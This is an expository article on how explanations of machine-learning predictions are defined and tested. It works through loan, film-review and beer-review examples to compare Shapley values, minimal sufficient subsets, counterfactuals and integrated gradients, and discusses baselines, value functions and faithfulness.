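# Should users choose which type of explanation an AI model gives them, and what must they know to choose well?

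## What is a ground-truth explanation of a model's prediction?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction about it. It derives its rules from past cases instead of having them written by its makers. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, doctors use them to support diagnosis, and judges in some countries consult them before granting bail. The pieces of the description, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a patch of an image, are the model's features. In many current models, above all deep neural networks, the features pass through so many layers of arithmetic that no one can tell by inspecting the arithmetic why the model made a given prediction. An explainer is a further method that takes the model and one input and explains the resulting prediction in terms a person can follow.

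### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will default, and refuses anyone above 25%. A woman applies and is refused because her estimate is 30%. The same model gives a typical past applicant 10%. That typical applicant can serve as the baseline, the reference input that stands for "no information", and the explanation then has to account for the gap of 20 percentage points. Researchers often use an all-black picture as the baseline for images, but there is no blank loan applicant, so someone has to choose a substitute.

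To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, suppose also that this model only adds up a separate amount for each of four features. Few real models are this simple.

| Feature | Applicant | Baseline | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | 0 | +11 points |
| Existing debt | £14,000 | £6,000 | +8 points |
| Yearly income | £24,000 | £27,000 | +3 points |
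| Years in current job | 6 | 4 | −2 points |

The last column is a feature attribution, a signed number for each feature. In most versions, these numbers add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. For a loan model, according to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), attributions show how influential each feature was for one specific applicant. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that much of the research on attribution builds on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. For a model that only adds, the formula gives exactly the figures in the table.

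A sufficient subset is a set of features that alone yields the same prediction (here, the refusal) when all the others take their baseline values. It lists features without assigning them amounts, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it yields the same prediction. For this applicant, missed payments and debt form the only minimal sufficient subset. Together they bring the estimate to 29%, whereas neither brings it above 25% alone or with her income.

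A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. The lender would have accepted her if she had missed no payments, which would have made her estimate 19%, or if her debt had been £6,000, which would have made it 22%.

All of these statements are true of the same model and the same refusal, but the applicant would learn something different from each. They differ in type because each uses a different criterion for what matters. Type is separate from format, since the lender could present the attribution as a bar chart, a list or a sentence without changing its content. Other explanations do not use features at all. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020), an Oxford doctoral thesis, also lists plain-language arguments for the prediction, influential training examples, and simpler models that imitate the original.

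### The need for a ground truth, and its two senses

Anyone can check an explanation of the four-feature loan model against the table. No such check is available for a neural network, and the explainer may be wrong. Many explainers only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs, and Camburu notes that they can infer correlations between inputs and predictions that do not reflect the model's inner workings. To test an explainer, researchers therefore need to compare its output with a ground-truth explanation, which is the one the explainer should return if it worked perfectly, under a stated definition of what it means for part of the input to matter.

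*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two senses of "ground truth". Ground truth about the world concerns the process that generated the data, such as whatever makes borrowers default. Ground truth about the model concerns the features that influence its output, whether or not the model has learned anything true about borrowers.

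A correct explanation of a model's prediction can be false as a claim about the world. Camburu recounts a well-known case in which researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In the records, patients with a history of asthma died less often than others because hospitals, knowing these patients were at higher risk, had treated them faster and with more attention. A model that learns from such records may lower its estimate of the risk whenever a patient's file lists asthma. "Asthma lowers the risk" would then correctly describe how the model predicts, even though it is false and dangerous as a medical claim. A doctor who relies on the model would need to know that it treats asthma this way.

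Most tests of explainers, including the one by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, use ground truth about the model, and the dispute over explanation types concerns that sense as well. But how does one obtain it for a model that nobody can read? Their answer is to construct artificial data in which they can alter one component of an input cleanly and then measure how far the output moves. The importance of component *j* is

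*g_j = f(x) − f(x without j)*,

where *f(x)* is the model's output for the input *x*. The approach comes from an earlier dataset of computer-generated birds, FunnyBirds, in which one can erase the wings or the beak and record the change in the model's score. With real data this is harder. Something has to take the place of the missing feature, and the resulting input may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's output for it says little about how the model normally works. The makers of FunnyBirds avoided this by including birds with missing parts in the training images.

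Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to silhouettes, time series and tables. Their time-series classifier scored only 0.63 on F1, a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. This did not matter for their purpose, because features also affect a poor model's output, and one can measure by how much.

None of the nine explainers tested matched the ground truth consistently across the different kinds of data. The best explainer for silhouettes scored only 0.38 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Scores for tables were higher but varied widely. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around the input, scored 0.56, and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, scored 0.60. The plain gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly, scored 0.98.

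Some of the gap between the last two scores, for the gradient and KernelSHAP, may reflect how the test defined the ground truth rather than any defect in KernelSHAP. For tables, the ground truth was the change in output when a feature drops by one step on a scale of a hundred, which is very nearly what the gradient measures. KernelSHAP, with the settings used in the test, instead compares the input with a baseline of zero, and the right answer to that question can be different. A ground truth therefore depends on someone first deciding what it means for a feature to matter. The choice of definition is a weaker explanation for the low scores on silhouettes, because the ground truth there was the effect of removing a whole part, which is closer to what several of the explainers try to estimate. The tests are also limited by their artificial setting, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard such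 tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

An easier way to get a known explanation is to write the model by hand. Camburu writes a few if-then rules that score film and beer reviews, so the reader can see exactly how each prediction is made. Even then, more than one explanation could be considered the true one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, not by whether it matches the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses the usual terms for these two qualities. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, if a program learns from human examples to write a short justification for each prediction, its justifications will read well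 but may not describe what the model did.

Suppose the lender's model in the loan case gave great weight to the applicant's postcode. An explanation that cited her debt instead would be unfaithful to the model but plausible, and it would probably satisfy both her and the loan officer.

Researchers have still relied heavily on plausibility, partly because it is easy to measure. They ask people to mark the important words or image regions, then compute the overlap with the explainer's choice. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023; XAI stands for explainable AI) cites a review of papers that proposed new explainers between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with at least one quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes a looser practice of showing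 a few examples that look reasonable but may be cherry-picked.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* mainly objects that humans and machines decide differently, so a human explanation cannot serve as the ground truth for a machine's. The harm is greatest when the model is wrong, because a convincing explanation then makes a bad prediction more credible. The paper cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations raised 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. It also acknowledges that plausible explanations can improve people's understanding of a single decision.

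Faithfulness alone would not be enough either. Camburu points out that one could explain any neural network's prediction by writing out the entire chain of functions that produced it. Such an explanation would be indisputably accurate but of no use to anyone.

The word "correct" can be confusing because papers use it differently. Camburu reserves "correctness" for an explanation that gives a sound argument for the right answer to the task, regardless of what the model did. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* contrasts correctness with plausibility, using "correctness" much as others use "faithfulness". When people say that a prediction has several correct explanations, they mean that several explanations are faithful to the model, each under its own definition of what it means to matter to the prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) still treats plausibility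 and faithfulness as the two key dimensions, and applies them to the explanations that large language models give of their own answers.

### The people involved

How useful an explanation is also depends on who receives it. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) proposed asking to whom a system is interpretable, and they worked through a loan application among other cases. The roles they describe, slightly regrouped, are as follows.

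- The **developer** builds the model, either within the lender or at an outside firm, and wants explanations in order to find faults and improve performance.
- The **deploying organisation** is the lender, whose senior staff decide how an estimate turns into an offer or a refusal.
- The **professional** works with the model's output. A loan officer may do little more than communicate a decision under rules that others have set; a doctor with a diagnostic model has much more room for judgement, and would also have to answer for the result.
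- The **person affected** is the applicant. She may be curious, may want to challenge the refusal, or may want to know how to get a lower risk score.
- The **auditor**, e.g., a financial regulator or an ombudsman, examines the system from outside.

Tomsett and colleagues also count the earlier applicants whose records the lender used for training and who may not know this. One person can hold several roles. For example, a driver using a route-planning app on a phone operates the system, makes the decision and is affected by the outcome.

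These people differ in what they know. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) rate developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field where the model is used, and doctors and bankers the opposite. They rate auditors in the middle on both, and patients and customers low on both. The groups also tend to look for different things in the same system. According to *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explanation methods, a developer may inspect data quality, an expert may ask whether a prediction agrees with knowledge of the field, and an affected person may ask why the outcome occurred or what could change it.

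"User" is a loose term. Camburu's thesis uses "end-users" for the patients and clients a decision is about, and treats doctors and judges separately. A broader and more practical definition covers anyone who acts on an explanation or is subject to the decision. This includes both the loan officer and the applicant, but not the engineer who installed the explainer.

Camburu's thesis and *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020), which she wrote with Giunchiglia, Foerster, Lukasiewicz and Blunsom, both leave the choice of explanation type to informed users. The question of whether end users should make that choice, and what they would have to know to choose well, comes from these two works.

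## How can one prediction have two correct explanations?

Sentiment analysis is the task of scoring how favourable a piece of text is. Camburu and colleagues use it for their examples because a few lines of hand-written rules can perform a crude version of it. Their simplest model scores film reviews from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), with 0 as neutral. It applies the first of these rules that fits:

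- if the review contains "very good", return 0.9;
- otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7;
- otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6;
- otherwise, return 0.

The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice." therefore scores 0.7. One can argue that only "nice" mattered, because the rule for "nice" produced the 0.7 and the rule for "good" was never applied. One can also argue that "good" mattered, because without "nice" the score would have been 0.6 rather than 0. Both arguments use the same complete knowledge of the model, but they define "matter" differently, and each definition is used by existing explainers.

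### The two definitions

Let *f(S)* be the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are available. With text, we can delete or blank out the other words. Other kinds of input need replacement values for the missing features, and the choice of values affects the result.

The Shapley value of feature *i*, for an input with *n* features, is

*φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]*,

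where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, including the empty one. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature *i* joins the features in *S*. The first bracket is a weight: of all the *n!* orders in which one could add the features, it is the share in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The sum is therefore the average change over all the orders.

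Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued for this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, of all explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have the following three properties.

- **Local accuracy:** the numbers add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
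- **Consistency:** if a change to the model leaves a feature contributing at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's number does not go down.

The proof takes the method of filling gaps as given. It also covers only explanations made up of numbers to be added, so it cannot rule out an explanation that is a set of features.

A minimal sufficient subset is such a set. It is a set *S* of the input's features for which

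*f(S) = f(x)*, and *f(S′) ≠ f(x)* for every smaller set *S′* within *S*.

Without the second condition, the full list of features would always qualify. In practice the equals sign has to allow some tolerance, and the choice can change the answer. Camburu and colleagues treat scores as different if they are at least 0.1 apart. With a slightly looser tolerance, "good" alone would also be sufficient for the review above, because 0.6 would count as the same score as 0.7. The loan example is similarly ambiguous, because missed payments and debt are sufficient for the refusal, but reproducing the exact estimate takes all four features.

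### Two reviews worked by hand

Only "good" and "nice" can affect the score of the sentence "The movie was good, it was actually nice." The model returns 0 with neither word, 0.6 with only "good", and 0.7 with "nice", whether or not "good" is present. "Nice" raises the score by 0.7 when added first and by 0.1 when added after "good", so its Shapley value is 0.4. "Good" raises the score by 0.6 when added first and by nothing when added after "nice", so its Shapley value is 0.3. The only minimal sufficient subset is {nice}.

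The disagreement is sharper for another of their examples, which scores 0.9: "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." Three words can affect this score, so there are eight combinations.

| Words available | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 0.6 |
| nice | 0.7 |
| nice, very | 0.7 |
| nice, good | 0.7 |
| very, good | 0.9 |
| nice, very, good | 0.9 |

The order in which we add the words doesn't change their places in the sentence, so "very" and "good" always form "very good" once both are present. The next table shows how much each word raises the score in each of the six orders.

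| Order of adding | nice | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| good, nice, very | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.367** | **0.117** | **0.417** |

Camburu and colleagues print the value for "very" as 0.116. By this measure, "nice" is about three times as important as "very". Yet the only minimal sufficient subset is {very, good}, which leaves out "nice".

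The same scores support a third answer, which Camburu and colleagues do not work out. Deleting only "very" or only "good" from the full review lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, while deleting only "nice" leaves it at 0.9. On this test, "very" and "good" matter equally, at 0.2 each, and "nice" does not matter at all. Each of the two deletions that lower the score is a simple counterfactual explanation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also used the drop after a single removal as the ground truth in their artificial images. Someone who had only the Shapley values might well wrongly expect deleting "nice" to lower the score more than deleting "very".

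### Neighbourhood and pointwise explanations

In her thesis, Camburu calls the two types neighbourhood and pointwise explanations. A neighbourhood explanation counts how features act in altered versions of the input as well as in the original. Shapley values are the main example. They come from game theory, where they were designed to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, so they take into account what each member could have earned in any smaller group. In the same way, "nice" gets credit because it would have produced a score of 0.7 by itself, even though "very good" made it unnecessary.

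A pointwise explanation counts only the features that the model uses on the input as it stands. The main kind is the minimal sufficient subset, which gives no credit to a feature that was only available as a substitute. The two explanations differ on whether "nice" counts, and they would still differ if both were lists.

Shapley explainers and those that find a minimal sufficient subset both run the model on altered inputs to determine what it returns when features are missing. A Shapley explainer averages the changes in the prediction, while the other looks for the smallest set of features that reproduces the prediction. Deleting features can therefore distort both types of explanation.

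Shapley explanations and minimal sufficient subsets often pick out the same features. For "The movie was good.", the Shapley value of "good" is 0.6, every other word gets zero, and the minimal sufficient subset is {good}. If "very good" is the only relevant phrase in a review, the Shapley values are 0.75 for "good" and 0.15 for "very", and the subset contains the same two words. Camburu and colleagues suspect that this overlap has hidden the difference between the two types. They point to papers that compared subset explainers such as L2X and INVASE with Shapley explainers on artificial data. The two types happened to agree on those data, but the papers did not mention that the types can disagree on other data.

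### Redundant words and words that cancel out

A Shapley explanation does not show whether the model needed all the features listed. Given 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", a reader cannot tell whether the score of 0.7 required both words or just one. A different model would give the same Shapley values if it returned 0.7 only when both words were present, 0.1 for "nice" alone and 0 for "good" alone. In that model, "nice" adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, which averages 0.4, while "good" adds 0 or 0.6, which averages 0.3. Minimal sufficient subsets do distinguish the two models, because the subset is {nice} for the original model and {nice, good} for the other.

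Subsets have a different weakness, which Camburu and colleagues show with three models of beer reviews. These models check for comments on taste, smell and appearance, and share the following rules.

- "Amazing" scores 1, "good" and "refreshing" 0.6, "peculiar" −0.3, "bad" −0.6 and "horrible" −1.
- Each of these words applies to the nearest word that names an aspect of the beer, such as "smell" or "tastes".
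- If several apply to the same aspect, the strongest one counts when they are all positive or all negative. Otherwise the model adds them up, and limits the result to the range from −1 to 1.
- A word that someone has blanked out keeps its place in the sentence but counts as neutral.

One model returns the score for taste and another returns the score for smell. The third adds up the scores for all aspects, with the same limits.

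The third model scores "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." as 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The words "amazing" and "appearance" alone also give 1, so they form a minimal sufficient subset. The model also used the good smell and the bad taste, but their effects cancelled out, so an explanation consisting of this subset omits both. A brewer reading that explanation would not learn that the bad taste lowered the score by 0.6.

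The Shapley values do include the cancelled words. Under the printed rules, they are 0.63 for "amazing", 0.33 for "good", −0.30 for "bad", 0.15 each for "appearance" and "smell", and 0.03 for "taste". (Camburu and colleagues print somewhat different figures, including 0.52 for "amazing" and 0.40 for "good", which do not follow from their rules.) But the Shapley values also describe this model poorly. They don't show that the cancellation is exact, and they make "smell" look several times as important as "taste", although the model treats appearance, smell and taste alike.

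### Effects that deletion creates

Removing a word from a review can make the remaining words combine in ways they originally did not. Camburu and colleagues call the results artefacts, and illustrate them with the model that scores only smell. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." a score of −0.3, because "peculiar" describes the smell and "horrible" describes the taste. The only minimal sufficient subset is {peculiar, smell}, which is arguably what a user would want to be told.

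The Shapley values are harder to interpret. The table below gives them for this review and for a version with "amazing" in place of "horrible". The comment about the smell is the same in both versions, and the model returns −0.3 for both.

| Word | "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." | "Tastes amazing, peculiar smell." |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes | +0.26 | −0.33 |
| horrible / amazing | −0.14 | +0.17 |
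| peculiar | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| smell | −0.29 | +0.02 |

In the "horrible" version, "Tastes" seems to matter twice as much as "peculiar", the word that actually describes the smell. In the "amazing" version its sign is reversed, even though the model does not use the comment on taste to score the smell. (The right-hand column follows the printed rules. Camburu and colleagues give other figures for it, such as −0.27 for "peculiar" and 0.02 for "Tastes", which do not.)

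The rule about the nearest aspect causes this. If "Tastes" is blanked out, "horrible" can apply only to "smell", and the smell score drops to −1. Restoring "Tastes" raises the score, so "Tastes" gets positive credit. The effect is reversed for "amazing". These numbers are a correct neighbourhood explanation because they accurately reflect how the model scores the review with words blanked out, but they mostly describe its behaviour on reviews that nobody wrote.

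Minimal sufficient subsets can have the same problem. The model that scores taste should return 1 for "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." Camburu and colleagues print 0.6, which conflicts both with their rule that "amazing" counts 1 and with their own Shapley values, which add up to 1. The review has two minimal sufficient subsets, each made up of "Tastes" and one of the two occurrences of "amazing". The subset with the second "amazing" is an artefact, because that word describes the smell in the full review and applies to the taste only after "smell" is removed. The Shapley values are the better guide here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

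Camburu and colleagues list only one subset for the review with the amazing appearance, but that review also has artefacts of this sort. If "appearance" is blanked out, "amazing" applies to whichever aspect remains. By the printed rules, {amazing, smell} and {amazing, taste} are therefore also minimal sufficient subsets. An explainer that returned either one would satisfy the formal definition but misrepresent what the reviewer praised.

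### Several genuine subsets

A prediction can also have more than one minimal sufficient subset without any artefact. The model for taste returns 0.6 for "Tastes good, refreshing.", and would return the same if either "good" or "refreshing" were missing, so {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing} are both minimal sufficient subsets. Ideally an explainer would return both, but Camburu and colleagues note that many, including L2X and INVASE, return only one. Another explainer, SIS, can return several subsets, but only if they don't overlap, so it cannot return both of these because they share "Tastes".

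The Shapley values for this review are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 each for "good" and "refreshing". The two adjectives rightly get equal values, but the values don't show whether the model needed both or either was enough. Deleting one word at a time works even less well here, because removing either adjective changes nothing while the other remains. The test would therefore suggest that only "Tastes" mattered.

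### Using both types together

A reader who has both explanations can fill some of these gaps, because each shows something the other doesn't. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice.", the subset {nice} shows that "nice" was enough for the score. The Shapley value of 0.3 for "good" shows that this word also influences the model when "nice" is absent.

Camburu and colleagues make the same argument about the beer with the amazing appearance. The Shapley values show that "good" and "bad" pull in opposite directions, and the subset {amazing, appearance} shows that the prediction does not change without those two words. They conclude that a reader with both explanations could infer that the good smell and the bad taste cancelled out.

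The two explanations do not establish that, though it is a sensible guess. Imagine a model that returns 1 whenever "amazing appearance" is present and otherwise adds up the scores for the other aspects. It would have the same minimal sufficient subset, and "good" and "bad" would still get positive and negative Shapley values from the combinations without "amazing appearance", even though nothing had cancelled out. Deleting "good" would distinguish the two models, because the model of Camburu and colleagues would then return 0.4, while the imagined one would still return 1. Camburu and colleagues leave how best to combine the two types of explanation to future research.

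### Two older examples

Two papers from 2017 had already touched on the problem, using simple mathematical functions. In the first, Lundberg and Lee used max(5, 4, 0). They told participants about three men who together earn money according to the highest number of questions any one of them answers correctly. The men get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earn $5. When asked to divide the credit, participants most often gave the men $3, $2 and $0.

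If the best player joins before the second-best, he adds $5 and the second-best adds nothing. If the second-best joins first, he adds $4 and the best player adds $1. Averaged over both orders, the best player adds $3 and the second-best adds $2, and these averages are their Shapley values. The minimal sufficient subset contains only the best player, because his score alone produces the $5.

Lundberg and Lee took the result as evidence that Shapley values agree with human intuition. Camburu objects that they imply, with only a graph, that every participant gave this answer, and that they don't report the number and characteristics of the participants or the instructions. She is partly mistaken, because the graph's caption gives the number of participants as 52 and presents the answer as the most common one. But the caption doesn't show how many people answered differently, and her complaint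 about the instructions stands, since the article describes the task in only a couple of sentences. The wording could have affected the answers, because a story about men sharing money prompts people to think about fairness, which is what Shapley values were designed for. The same people might have answered differently if asked which man's score determined the payment.

Lundberg and Lee also asked 30 people about a "sickness score" that is 5 with either fever or cough and 2 with both, and again reported that the answers agreed with Shapley values more than with the alternatives. Two later studies support this finding but don't settle which type of explanation to choose. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 people a decision tree for the risk of a disease. They told them that fever and cough together raised a person's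 risk from 20 to 80, and asked how much of the 60-point increase was due to each symptom. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values, while fewer people gave more weight to one symptom or the other. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) asked 33 people similar questions about four small models and also reported agreement with Shapley values.

In the decision tree study, however, the high risk required both symptoms, so the minimal sufficient subset was {fever, cough}, which is just as compatible with an equal split. The max example is more informative, because participants could have given the best player all $5 and mostly did not. Participants in all these studies had to divide up a total, though, so their answers show which division people find natural, but not whether they would have preferred a different kind of explanation.

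The second example comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced a method called integrated gradients. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, changing all the features together, and adds up how much each one affects the output along the way. The example uses the function min(*x₁*, *x₂*), with (1, 3) as the input and (0, 0) as the baseline. *x₁* is the smaller of the two all along the line, so only *x₁* affects the output, and it gets all the credit. Shapley values come from changing one feature at a time. The output stays at 0 until both have changed, so the one that changes last gets the credit, and on average each receives half. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

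Camburu cites this remark as the only earlier hint she knew of that there are two types of ground-truth explanation. But the example does not fit her two types neatly. The minimal sufficient subset, which the 2017 paper does not discuss, contains both features, because min(1, 0) and min(0, 3) are both 0. Shapley values also attribute the prediction to both features, while integrated gradients gives a different answer.

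This is because integrated gradients uses points that the other two methods don't use. For example, the functions min(*x₁*, *x₂*) and *x₁x₂*/3 are both 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), and both 1 at (1, 3). The Shapley values and the minimal sufficient subset depend only on these four points, so they are the same for both functions. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x₁* for the first function, but half to each feature for the second. So there are other types of explanation besides neighbourhood and pointwise ones.

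Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that it is the only method that follows a single path from the baseline to the input and always gives equal credit to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Its numbers add up to the change in the output, as Shapley values do, but they can differ from Shapley values because the method lacks the consistency property that Lundberg and Lee require. Each proof shows which method follows from a given list of requirements, but someone still has to choose the requirements.

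### Do such simple models prove anything?

Camburu and colleagues give two reasons for studying a few if-then rules, even though these are far simpler than a deep neural network. They argue that one can check an explanation only against a model whose workings are known, and that the behaviour they describe is likely to persist in complex models. Earlier research had found that neural networks sometimes rely on simple combinations of input features, much as these rules do.

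The examples are enough to support the main claim, because two definitions that give different answers for even one model, however simple, are different definitions. The rules used here are also not unusual, since the two types of explanation disagree when a model treats one word as a substitute for another.

The examples cannot show how often, or by how much, the types disagree in models that people use. The abstract of Camburu's thesis states that there is "often" more than one ground-truth explanation, but hand-picked reviews do not support a claim about frequency. They also do not show how serious the artefacts are in practice. In the beer models, a rule determines what happens when a word is blanked out. A neural network has no such rule, and blanking out a word may produce more or less serious artefacts than in the beer models.

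### Several explanations of a network's internal workings

More recent research has found a similar problem in explanations that do not use input features. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network by finding the algorithm that its internal parts carry out. A common approach is to find a circuit, meaning a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then work out what each unit in the circuit computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria lead to a single answer. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. They also took two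 candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the network. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to parts of the network that passed the standard causal test perfectly, including matches for both algorithms.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers.

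The reviews above have several explanations mainly because "matter" has several definitions. Méloux and colleagues kept the definition fixed and still found many explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The closest parallel among the reviews is "Tastes good, refreshing.", which has two genuine subsets. A user who has chosen a type of explanation may therefore still have to choose among explanations of that type, and in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not leave only one. They acknowledge that they used toy networks and that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale needs to show why.

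## What other assumptions does an explanation carry?

A user who asks for Shapley values, or for a minimal sufficient subset, has chosen a definition of what it means for a feature to matter. The answer also depends on several other choices, usually made by whoever wrote or installed the explainer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed methods that give each feature a number and concluded, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They trace the differences between methods to five choices and propose a checklist for reporting them. Most explainers involve only some of the five.

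| Choice | Plain question | Explainers it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley explainers |
| Value function | What does the model predict when a feature is missing? | Shapley explainers |
| Path | By what route from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, methods that cover up parts of an image |
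| Conservation rule | What total does the method share out, and how? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

### Compared with what?

The loan applicant's attribution compared her with a typical past applicant, who owed £6,000. She might prefer a comparison with someone who owes £14,000, as she does, but is otherwise typical. The model's estimate for that person is 18%, so the gap to explain shrinks from 20 points to 12, and debt contributes nothing. The minimal sufficient subset also shrinks, from missed payments and debt to missed payments alone, which are enough to raise the estimate from 18% to 29%. Both explanations are correct, but they compare her with different people. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, gives a similar case, in which someone wants a comparison only with people of her own age and income, so those two features get no credit.

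In the loan model, changing the reference value for debt changes only the credit for debt. When features interact, changing one feature's reference value can also change the credit for other features. Sarpong and Commey use the function *f = x₁x₂* with the input (1, 1). If the reference is (0, 0), Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each feature ½. If the reference is (1, 0), *x₁* gets 0 and *x₂* gets 1, so the credit for *x₂* doubles even though its own reference value is still 0.

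If integrated gradients uses an all-black image as its reference, it always gives black pixels a score of zero, even if the model recognises an object by its blackness. This is because the method multiplies each pixel's effect by its difference from the reference.

Many Shapley explainers use the average prediction over a dataset as the reference. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that this average may not match the prediction for any actual case. If half of a lender's applicants had an estimate of 2% and the other half 18%, an explanation would compare each applicant's estimate with the average of 10%, which no applicant received.

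### What does the model predict when a feature is missing?

A Shapley value depends on the model's output when some features are missing, but most models need a value for every feature. The simplest solution is to take the missing values from a single reference input, as the loan example does. Many explainers instead try many values from past data and average the outputs. Someone then has to decide whether to draw those values from all past cases or only from cases with similar values for the remaining features. For example, to fill in the debt of an applicant who earns £24,000, an explainer could use the debts of all past applicants or only those of applicants who earned about £24,000.

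The rule for this is the value function *v(S)*, which appeared as *f(S)* in the Shapley formula. The two main versions are

- **interventional:** *v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]*, where the missing features *X_rest* vary as they do in the whole population, whatever the values *x_S* of the available features;
- **conditional:** *v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]*, where the missing features vary only as they do among cases that share the values *x_S*.

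*E* stands for the average. Papers use different names for these versions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the conditional version "observational". Watson calls the interventional version "marginal", and uses "interventional" for a third version, in which setting one feature also changes the features it causes.

A small example shows how much the two versions can differ. Suppose the model is *f = 3x*, and the data also contain a feature *z* that the model does not use. The two features are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For the person in question, both equal 1. The average value of *x* among people with *z* = 1 is 0.8, so the conditional version predicts 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from *z* alone.

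| Features available | Interventional *v(S)* | Conditional *v(S)* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *x* | 3 | 3 |
| *z* | 0 | 2.4 |
| *x* and *z* | 3 | 3 |

In the interventional version, *x* adds 3 whether it comes first or second, and *z* never adds anything, so the Shapley values are 3 and 0. In the conditional version, *x* adds 3 if it comes first but only 0.6 after *z*, for an average of 1.8, and *z* adds 2.4 if it comes first but nothing after *x*, for an average of 1.2. Both pairs of values add up to the prediction of 3.

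The conditional values also depend on *z*. If this person's *z* were −1, the model would still return 3, and the interventional values would still be 3 and 0. The conditional values would become 4.2 and −1.2, because a *z* of −1 is associated with a low prediction, and *x*'s value must be larger for the two to add up to 3. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

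The value function also affects which subsets are minimal and sufficient. If *x* and *z* were perfectly correlated, the conditional value function would predict 3 from *z* alone, so {*z*} would be a minimal sufficient subset even though the model ignores *z*.

#### Credit for a feature the model does not use

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data. They used a United States survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts whether someone will die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index got no credit under the interventional values, but it got some under the conditional values because it is correlated with features in the model. Including body mass index in the conditional explanation also made the credit for the other features relatively lower.

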